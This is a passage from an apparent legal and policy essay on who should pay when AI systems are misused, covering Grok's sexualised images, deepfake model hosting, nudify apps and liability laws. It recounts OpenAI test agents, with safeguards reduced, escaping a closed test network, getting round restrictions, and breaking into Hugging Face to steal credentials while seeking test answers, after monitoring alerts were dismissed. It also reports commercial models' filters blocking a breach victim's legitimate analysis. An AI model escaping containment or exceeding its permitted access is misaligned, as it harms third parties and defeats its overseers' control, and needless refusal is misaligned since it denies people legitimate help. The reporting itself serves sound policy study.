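X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January. The following week it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothes. This was quick compared with most lawsuits, but Grok was posting an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If the rate was steady, more than half of the 1.8 million images had appeared before Ofcom contacted X. A notice rule that took effect only when the regulator contacted X would have come too late for the victims in those images.

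The limit on free users significantly reduced the number of images. It may also have deterred some people, because customers who pay by card are easier to identify. Virginia's attorney general, however, argues that it simply made the pictures profitable. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. xAI had shown that it could refuse such requests on X, so it probably had the technical means to close this gap.

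In June, the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### What made xAI act, and what has happened since

The first restriction came a day before Ofcom's deadline. Victims were complaining publicly, the press was covering the story, and several governments had begun to object. Any of these pressures could have led the company to act, and their effects are impossible to separate. At that point, fines had played a part only as a threat.

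More investigations followed. Ofcom opened a formal case on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). On 23 January, 35 attorneys general issued a joint demand (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). The European Commission opened its case on 26 January (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). In May, the Paris prosecutor asked judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

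Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that the regulator can fine the company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. During its enquiries Ofcom found a separate flaw that let some accounts see pornography without an age check. X fixed the flaw as soon as Ofcom raised it, and in October Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding and narrowed the investigation to illegal content. An investigation can evidently improve a firm's safeguards before any penalty, at least when the repair is cheap.

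The European case concerns X's duty to assess the risks of its service. X filed three annual risk reports, but Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok, the product that caused the trouble, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission will have to decide whether a platform may choose what its assessment covers.

American officials are relying mainly on consumer protection law. Baltimore sued in March, arguing that xAI had promoted Grok as safe for everyday users (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the surrender of any illegal profits. Virginia alleges that the companies left out industry-standard safeguards and then misled the public about the changes they made in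 January.

This kind of claim is strongest against a firm that promised safeguards and did not provide them. A rival that promised nothing might be safer from it, which could give firms a reason to promise less. The claim also treats users as the people the firm misled, but many of the women in the pictures may never have used Grok.

Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament and one of the victims, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). A firm could pay damages and change nothing, but it would be in contempt of court if it ignored such an order.

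xAI says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that those people should be prosecuted. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported that the company sued one of them in July. Suing a few users may deter others, but it cannot do much about millions of pictures, and most of the people who asked for them probably could not pay for the harm.

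In the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX told investors that it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. That is about €150 for each of the Center's three million images, but the amount per image may be lower because the figure also covers other disputes about Grok.

### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 an operator's own system did the damage without anyone misusing it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when run as agents, which are systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents got out of a test network that was supposed to be closed and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other people. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that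 the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the victim found. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the dates when its staff missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert from late June, which Axios found in OpenAI's technical report.

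| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The managers who handled the July problems did not grasp the significance of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity put an internal service out of action | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing |
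| 11 to 12 July | Agents gained control of Hugging Face machines and collected passwords and other credentials | Hugging Face detected the break-in and contained it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face made the attack public without knowing who was behind it | It had also reported the attack to the police |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in |
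| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility | It worked with Hugging Face on the investigation |

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping the test on 27 June, two weeks before it happened. No customers depended on the test, so a pause would have done little more than delay research. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

OpenAI also had less control than it had assumed. An image service can prevent a picture by refusing the request, but these agents found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI could still have switched off the whole test.

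The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models it offers to the public, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Neither company has estimated the cost of the damage.

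Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had found the activity internally. An OpenAI alert did lead the company to the agents, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. A victim with fewer engineers might have taken much longer to notice.

Liability has had little visible influence on the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its security models. Firms that expect to work together may prefer such an arrangement to a lawsuit, but it does little to warn other operators. Alabama's attorney general, however, has sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

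Even so, OpenAI locked away the research model that had caused most of the damage, delayed some training and tightened its test networks. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour and published a report. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Publicity about one firm's accident seems to have led other firms to disclose theirs. Nuclear operators try to bring out such information through private inspections.

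The episode also included a clear case of over-blocking. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. An operator that had to pay for every attack would have reason to make such filters even stricter.

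### Models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is also a host in the ordinary sense, and so is Civitai, a site where people share modified image models. They can't see what someone does with a model after downloading it, but they can read its name and description.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, used this public information to find almost 35,000 models built to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. About 96 per cent imitated women, and many carried signs that their makers intended them for intimate images. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of more than 400 downloads each. Download counts don't measure how many pictures people made, since a downloaded model may be used every day or never.

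The models broke the hosts' own terms of service, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*. A few academics found tens of thousands of them from their descriptions, so the hosts could have done so too. Civitai also had warning in August 2023, when the technology site 404 Media published *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, which described how Civitai users shared models of real people.

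Civitai adopted a general ban only after 21 months and a threat to its income. In May 2025 its card payment processor stopped serving it. That same week, Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, telling users that possible new payment partners required this. It also cited new laws, which may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the payment companies mattered most.

A payment company can threaten to cut off a site's revenue without having to find individual models or prove that anyone suffered harm. This makes it a powerful gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, but also a crude one. Civitai's ban removed models for putting a film star in a historical costume along with those for making fake nudes, and the models' makers had no court to appeal to.

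The models stayed in circulation after the ban. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved copies of more than 5,000 of them from Civitai to Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study. American sex advertisements also moved to other sites after Backpage closed, but a model is even easier to move because anyone who has downloaded it has a perfect copy.

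### "Nudify" apps in the Apple and Google stores

An app store reviews each app before listing it and can try it out, though it does not handle the pictures either. Google's rules ban apps that claim to undress people, and Apple bans overtly sexual material.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested the stores' enforcement in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (2026). In January 2026 it found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could turn a picture of a clothed woman into a nude or nearly nude one. Its researchers used pictures of women who did not exist, so the tests harmed nobody. After the group complained, Apple said it had removed 28 apps and Google said it had suspended several.

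The apps together had more than 700 million downloads and had earned about $117 million. Many also did ordinary photo editing or swapped faces, so the downloads greatly overstate the number of people who wanted fake nudes. If the stores took their usual commission of 15 to 30 per cent, they earned between about $18 million and $35 million from these apps. This is a small sum for either company and probably does not explain why the apps stayed up. A more likely reason is the work of testing every photo app and arguing with developers whose apps are mostly harmless.

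Apple had faced the same complaint in April 2024, when it removed three such apps after 404 Media sent it links to them. Journalists had found the apps through Instagram advertisements that openly promised nude pictures. An app's store page may look innocent, so a reviewer who reads only that page can miss the problem. Searching for the apps' advertisements would have taken Apple a few minutes.

In both cases the stores removed the apps that outsiders had found, much as a notice rule would require. After the first complaint, Apple did not search thoroughly enough to prevent the second, 21 months later. The stores also did not treat all apps alike. In January 2026 three American senators asked them to remove X and Grok, but Grok's app was still available later that month. A store loses very little by removing an obscure photo editor, but removing a famous social network would anger millions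 of customers.

### Resold access and rented computers

Attackers who break into computer networks often need someone else's AI model. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, so the organisations attacked also had some control.

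A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on. If the requests pass through its machines, it can read them, and an honest reseller could refuse the dangerous ones. An illicit reseller attracts customers because it does not ask who they are. Making it liable would achieve little, since it is usually as hard to find as the attackers.

The firm that runs the model also receives every request. Hundreds of strangers may send requests under one customer's name, but the firm can notice when that account suddenly sends far more requests than before, or sends them from many countries. It can then close the account without knowing who the strangers are.

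Microsoft describes one such case in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). In July 2024 it discovered that a group had stolen customers' credentials for its AI service and was selling access. Some buyers made sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft cut off the group's access, sued in December and later named four men, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. No law made Microsoft pay for the pictures, but the thieves were abusing its paying customers' accounts. This gave it a commercial reason to act that it would not have had if only strangers had been harmed.

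A cloud provider that only rents out machines usually knows less. It can see the customer's name, any complaints, how much computing the customer uses, and how much data goes in and out. Hospitals and banks would not rent from a provider that also monitored what their software was doing.

The OpenAI incident suggests that a supplier may notice little when its service is misused. During the attack, the agents used accounts on four other online services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of these services itself. The accounts may have looked to those owners much like any other customer's.

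### After the developer has published the model

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no cloud provider to stop him, and the developer can no longer step in. The deepfake models in the Oxford study were versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open-weight image models. In November 2022 Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, published a new version after filtering sexual pictures out of its training data. Many users complained and kept using the older version, which they already had. The filter could make only the new model safer, so a developer that wants to prevent this kind of misuse has to act before its first release.

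Open weights also make it harder to find out who is responsible. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own agents and came forward. If a stranger had run an open model at home, no company would have had records like OpenAI's. Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue except the developer, who could have done nothing about the attack by then. OpenAI expects open models to be capable of similar attacks soon.

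Making developers pay for all such harm might discourage them from publishing capable models. This could prevent some attacks, but Hugging Face would have lost GLM-5.2, the model it used to investigate one. The model helped the company finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and let it keep the stolen credentials on its own machines.

The table lists the cases in rough order of the firm's control over the harm.

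| Case | What the firm could do | What it knew, and when | Delay | What made it act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok images | Refuse each request or switch off image editing | Staff warnings in 2025; a regulator's message on 5 January 2026 | Three days from that message to the first limit; gaps remained in June | Public anger, the press and regulators' threats |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | Stop the test | Signs in late May and an alert on 27 June 2026 | About three weeks from the alert | Its own monitoring, on 19 July |
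| Microsoft, stolen and resold access | Cut off the stolen accounts | Discovered the theft in July 2024 | About five months from discovery to the lawsuit | Its own policy and the abuse of its customers' accounts |
| Civitai, models of real people | Remove models and ban uploads | Press reports from August 2023 | 21 months to a general ban | Payment companies, and to some extent new laws |
| Apple and Google, "nudify" apps | Test apps and remove them | Apple had a similar complaint in April 2024 | Apple still listed such apps 21 months later | Journalists and a watchdog group |
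| Cloud providers, AI-assisted attacks | Close an account or end a contract | Usually only billing details, traffic and complaints | Varies with how soon someone complains | Usually a complaint |
| Developers of open-weight models | Nothing about existing copies | Possible misuse, before release | No later chance to stop it | Stability AI filtered a later version by its own decision |

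## Laws and proposals that charge AI hosts, operators and developers

The main laws and bills on AI misuse are milder than the hundred's liability, which depended only on the damage. Most of them make a firm pay only if it has ignored a complaint or sold a defective product. A few would punish the supply of certain tools whether or not anyone had complained, and some bills would protect developers from claims altogether.

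### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) deals separately with misusers and platforms. A person who knowingly publishes an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent faces up to two years in prison if the publication causes harm or is meant to. The maximum is three years if the picture shows a child. AI fakes count if a reasonable person could not tell them from real pictures.

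Platforms must remove such pictures on request. The person shown, or someone acting for her, identifies the picture in a signed request and states a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

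The Act gives the victim no claim of her own against the platform, whereas the hundred paid the owner of the ruined house. A platform that removes a picture after 47 hours owes nothing.

The removal duty covers only pictures published on the platform, so it fits a social network better than an app that gives a fake privately to one user. The FTC has nevertheless applied it to operators, sending warning letters on 20 May to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. In its template for these letters, the FTC objects that the site gives people no way to request removal, but says this is not a formal finding. A site could answer that objection by adding a request form and still make new pictures.

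Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, reports that the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading technology companies before the deadline and that federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints about platforms that missed the 48-hour limit. There is little sign yet of fines against platforms.

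The Act may still lead some platforms to look for misuse. Orrick advises them to detect and block such pictures before anyone complains, because the 48-hour limit is so short. It suggests using software that stores a digital fingerprint of each reported picture and recognises altered copies. A new fake has no stored fingerprint, so this would mainly stop people from reposting the same picture.

Platforms also have reason to remove too much. The Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, and it gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. Miers's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* accepts that such images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Germany's NetzDG prompted similar warnings, which the first reports under that law did not support. But the American penalty can apply to a single picture,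 not just to systematic failures, so the pressure to remove is probably stronger than in Germany.

### California's rule for suppliers

California's law also covers the firms that keep a nudify service running. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, says that the main wrongdoers are often anonymous, overseas or judgment-proof. It gives hosting providers and payment processors as examples of firms that could pay instead. It compares them with hotels, which are liable in California if they knowingly allow human trafficking on their premises.

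California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one whose primary purpose is to create sexual fakes, and it comes close to making operators of these services strictly liable. The law treats the operator as having made and disclosed the pictures, and presumes it knew the person shown had not consented unless it can produce that person's written agreement. An operator cannot defend itself by showing that it told users not to undress people without permission.

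A supplier is liable only if it knowingly facilitates the abuse or recklessly helps it. Courts presume that it did so if a victim or public prosecutor has sent it sufficient evidence about the service and it has not stopped supplying the service within 30 days. A service that makes 1,000 fakes a day could make another 30,000 in that time.

A victim can recover her losses or choose a fixed award of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She can also claim the defendant's profits and punitive damages. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the violation was malicious, without proving that anyone suffered harm. The limit was $2,500 under the general consumer law they had used before.

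TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the bill could apply to electricity companies, landlords and even cleaning contractors, and that suppliers would pay for harm done by someone else. Legislators partly addressed the first objection by specifying what a notice must contain, and they exempted internet providers that merely carry traffic. Householders could have made the second objection in 1715, but unlike the suppliers, they had no month's warning and could not avoid the risk by dropping a customer.

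TechNet wanted only prosecutors to be able to sue suppliers. That would protect suppliers from weak private claims, but a victim would get nothing from them unless a prosecutor took up her case.

The words "primary purpose" leave a large gap in AB 621. In January, when Grok was making sexualised pictures, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told CalMatters (2026) that the law was meant to address this. The state demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). But xAI could argue that people use Grok mainly for other things. If a court agreed, the presumptions would not apply, and a victim would have to prove what xAI knew.

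### Letters to the app stores

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, tried the same approach on Apple and Google in July 2026. TechSpot reports that he told them to remove eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's, and gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. He accused the companies of helping to sell illegal pictures by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

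The makers had advertised these apps mostly as face-swapping tools, so the stores could also dispute the apps' primary purpose. The possible penalty is just as uncertain, because AB 621 does not specify whether each app or each sale counts as a violation. If each of the 13 apps counted as one violation, the total would be $325,000, a trivial amount for either company. If each sale counted, the penalty for 1,000 sales would be $25 million.

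In September Chiu sent a similar letter to Meta about advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to CADE Project's *San Francisco targets Meta over AI-generated child abuse ads*, the Tech Transparency Project had found more than 350 advertisements that used images of minors and linked to apps for making sexual pictures or videos.

Despite the pressure, nudify apps were still in the stores in December. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against these apps for the group UltraViolet, wrote in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that both companies still offered Grok. She cited a Wired investigation into more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. She also says that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps, about 33 times the $117 million that the apps found in January had earned in total. The larger figure presumably includes Grok and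 other general apps, so most of that money may be unrelated to fake nudes.

### Liability for defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The victim need not have bought or used the product, so a woman could bring a claim if a colleague used an AI tool to turn her photograph into a fake nude.

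She would have to show that the app was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The maker might reply that the app worked as designed, but a court must consider how people could be expected to use the product, and it would be hard to call fake nudes an unforeseeable use of a nudify app. For a general photo editor, the dispute would be about what its filters should have caught. If the victim proved a defect, the maker could not reduce the damages it owed by arguing that her colleague was also to blame.

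The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover humiliation alone. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not.

The directive sets no overall cap on liability, although the previous one let countries set a cap of at least €70 million for deaths and injuries from identical products. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

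In some cases a distributor or online marketplace can also be liable if the victim cannot find a responsible firm in the EU. It can avoid liability by naming such a firm, or its own supplier, within a month. The Statute of Winchester similarly let a hundred (a division of a county) avoid liability by handing over the robbers.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept fault-based liability but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that a firm's carelessness caused the harm. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim whose loss falls outside the product directive must therefore rely mostly on national law.

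US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would let people sue an AI developer in federal court over a defective design or a missing warning. An operator could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. American courts usually ask whether a safer design was practical, so a design claim would resemble a claim based on fault. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

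Product law is also hard to apply to harm from a system that nobody has sold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, so there may have been no product on the market to call defective.

### Banning the tool

A ban can apply before anyone has been hurt. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools, and used its Crime and Policing Bill to create an offence of making or supplying them. This offence suits an app that exists only to undress people in images, but it is much harder to apply to a general image model that can do the same thing when given a short prompt.

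Members of the European Parliament dealt with this problem in 2026, when they backed a ban as an amendment to the EU's AI Act. It exempted systems with effective safeguards against such pictures. The exemption makes the ban resemble fault-based liability, because a regulator must decide how good a filter has to be. The AI Act's fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

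Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both Grok's pictures and the law. He thinks the law is so broad that it clearly violates the constitutional protection of free speech. If a court struck it down, Minnesota would have less protection than a narrower law could have given.

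### Shields for developers

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. An Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect the developers of the most powerful models from claims over disasters such as an attack that kills 100 people. Developers would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection if they caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

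Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would make an AI developer immune from claims by clients who were harmed when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relied on its tool. To qualify, the developer would need to have published details of how the model worked and where it failed. The bill mostly covers mistakes rather than misuse, but it offers the same exchange of immunity for information.

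Supporters of shields argue that the person who breaks the law should answer for it, and that a developer cannot follow what millions of users do. They also fear that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and favour firms with large legal departments. Their argument is strongest when the user is a professional such as a doctor, who can check an AI tool's advice and already owes the patient a duty of care. A man making a fake nude has no such duty, so he is not a useful check on the tool.

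The Illinois conditions would reward a firm for describing its safety work. Once the firm had published an honest report, it would gain little legal protection from building a better filter, unless keeping the old one was reckless.

| Rule | Who pays | Does fault matter? | What frees the payer | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot Act, 1715 | Residents of the hundred | No | Nothing, once rioters have damaged a building | None, but only property damage counts |
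| Take It Down Act | Platform | Yes, it must have failed to comply with its duties | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation, with no overall limit |
| AB 621, operators | Whoever runs a deepfake pornography service | Knowledge matters, but courts presume it | The person's written consent | $250,000 per work for fixed awards; none for proven losses |
| AB 621, suppliers | Firms that keep such a service running | Yes, knowledge or recklessness | Ending the service within 30 days avoids the presumption | The same as for operators |
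| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, and sometimes a distributor or marketplace | No, but the product must be defective | A few defences; a distributor can name another firm | None |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developer, and sometimes the operator | In practice, often | A reasonably safe design and adequate warnings | Courts would set damages |
| European Parliament's nudification ban | Supplier or user of the banned system | Mainly through the test of safeguards | Effective safeguards | €35 million or 7 per cent of revenue |
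| Illinois shield (bill) | Developer, only in extreme cases | Yes, intent or recklessness | Published safety reports, if it was not reckless | None for developers outside the shield |

### Does Section 230 cover what a model produces?

AB 621 does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. Section 230 gives immunity only for content that someone else provides, so the reach of AB 621 depends partly on who counts as the provider of the words or pictures that an AI model produces.

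Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that an older version of ChatGPT claimed a court had found Lemley liable for stealing trade secrets. No court had, but he has written about trade secrets, which may explain the error. If no website had made the accusation, it is hard to say that anyone except the model's operator provided it.

Henderson and colleagues think an AI system's claim to immunity depends on how it works. A system that only quotes other websites resembles a search engine, which has a good claim, while one that composes new sentences has a weaker claim. A rule that protected only quotation would give firms a reason to build systems that quote. These might invent fewer accusations, but they would be less useful for explaining long documents.

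A fake nude combines the user's photograph and request with a naked body generated by the model. According to California's legislative analysis, a platform loses immunity if it helps to create unlawful content, which would expose the operator to liability. An app store has a better claim to immunity because it only lists somebody else's app. This may be why Chiu's letters also stress the payments that the stores process and the commission they keep.

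A 2023 Senate bill would have removed any Section 230 immunity for generative AI. Henderson and colleagues oppose general immunity but also warn against broad liability. They want rules that encourage firms to invest in specific technical safeguards. Judges would need to understand a lot about how the models work to apply such rules.

### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defence of negligence, or fault-based liability, as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. One of his reasons is that under strict liability a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, the same imbalance that leads a strictly liable host to over-block. A court applying negligence can consider the wider benefits, if anyone in the case raises them.

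He would strengthen negligence law in two ways. Courts would let people claim for financial or emotional injury if a model behaved much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also let a jury hear a case without further proof of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or clearly fell short of what people could expect. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit both rules. It is less clear whether a fake nude would, because the model did what a person asked.

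Ramakrishnan also thinks that any liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Even strict liability does not fully remove this problem, because a victim must still prove that the model caused the harm, and the firm's own tests and logs may be the best proof. He concludes that officials or independent experts need the power to check models before anyone is hurt.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, defends strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. He is mainly concerned with disasters so large that no firm could pay for them. Suppose a careless decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing £1 trillion of harm. The average harm is £100 million, but a firm worth £10 billion can lose no more than it is worth, so the decision costs it only £1 million on average. If the same decision also has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident, a punitive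 award of £990 million for that accident would make up the £99 million difference.

The hundred never owed more than the damage before the court, whereas Weil's proposal would make a firm pay for harm that had not happened. A court would have to estimate the chance of that harm and the chance of the small accident that did happen. If the small accident were ten times less likely than the court estimated, the award would need to be ten times larger, and the firm could barely pay it. The proposal would also do little for victims of fake nudes, whose harm is small enough for an ordinary court to price.

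### Charging the seller for all misuse

The proposal closest to the hundred's liability would make sellers pay for whatever harm their customers do with a product, whether by accident or on purpose. The argument is that among a million users, some will be careless and a few malicious whatever the instructions say, and only the seller can change the design for all of them. The seller can add the expected cost of the harm to the price. If customers still buy the product at the higher price, it was worth the harm, and if they don't, it was probably better to stop selling it.

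Workers' compensation is an encouraging precedent. Most injured workers once bore their own losses. Laws that made employers pay regardless of fault gave employers a reason to put guards on machines and make workers use them. On this view, punitive damages would be a mistake, because a firm charged more than the harm it causes may withdraw a product that people are better off having.

Critics reply that for AI tools such a rule would amount to a ban. A machine guard works because the worker does not want to lose a finger, but a misuser looks for a way around a filter. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. A man who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting his picture. If the operator closes his account after three refusals, the chance falls to about 14 per cent, at least until he opens another account. So the operator can make misuse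 less likely to succeed, but it may have to track users closely and refuse anonymous customers.

How the seller earns money also affects whether the rule works as a ban. A paid image service could raise its price, but a developer that gives away open weights has no price to raise and can't refuse customers, so it would have to stop publishing or hope that nobody sued. Liability for a single attack on a power grid could also bankrupt a firm whose model had done far more good than harm.

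Workers' compensation limits that last risk by paying set amounts for each type of injury. A similar scale for AI misuse might set a payment of £5,000 for a fake nude that reached the victim's workplace. Insurers could price fixed payments more easily than open-ended claims, and the victim would not have to describe her humiliation to a jury to get the money. But she would get no more than £5,000 even if she lost her job because of the picture.

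## Control over the source of harm: how an AI operator differs from a neighbour

Making someone pay for another person's crime is easier to justify if the payer could have prevented it. Two disputes over riot damage concerned how much power the payer needs. In 1871 members of the US Congress debated whether counties without police should have to pay. In 2008 and 2009 English judges disagreed about whether a company could claim compensation for a riot at a detention centre it ran.

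### The hundred in the US Congress

Congress wrote the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1871 mainly to suppress the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group that terrorised Black people in the southern states. Just before the Senate voted on it, Senator Sherman proposed making the inhabitants of any place where a riot happened pay for the damage. His amendment covered people whom rioters whipped, wounded or killed, and buildings they destroyed. It applied only if the rioters acted because of the victim's race or to interfere with somebody's legal rights.

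In 1961 the US Supreme Court held that nobody could sue a city under the main civil remedy in the 1871 Act, relying entirely on the defeat of Sherman's proposed amendment. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978), Justice Brennan traced the amendment's history and concluded that the Court had misread the debate. The amendment went through three versions.

| Version | Who would pay | When they would owe |
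|---|---|---|
| Sherman's original | Any inhabitant of the county, city or parish, out of private property | Whenever such a riot did harm |
| First compromise | The county, city or parish, if the rioters had not paid within two months of the judgment | Whenever such a riot did harm |
| Final version | Anyone who knew of the planned wrong and had power to help prevent it | Only if that person neglected or refused to act |

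Sherman wanted rich southerners to know that if they did not raise the hue and cry, "their property will be holden responsible". His original amendment, like English robbery law before 1585, would have let a victim collect the whole sum from one rich resident. A planter who might have to pay it would have had a strong reason to restrain the Klan.

The Senate passed the compromise, but the House rejected it. The compromise was harsher than most of the state riot laws Sherman cited as precedents. A county would have owed money even if it had no warning of the riot, had no police powers, or had done everything it reasonably could.

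Representative Burchard objected that counties usually had no control of the police. Representative Blair said of the English precedent, "The parallel of the hundred does not in the least meet the case." He argued that the hundred had a duty to keep the peace before it had to pay for neglecting it. Congress would be charging counties for neglecting a duty that nobody had given them.

Blair's description of the hundred was too favourable, since the Riot Act made residents pay even if they had neglected nothing. His main objection was that the Constitution did not let Congress give new duties to counties, which the states had created. Representative Poland would have let victims sue a town in federal court if its own state required it to keep the peace. The vote was therefore partly about which government could impose the duty, so it is weaker than it first appears as evidence that Congress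 thought such charges unfair.

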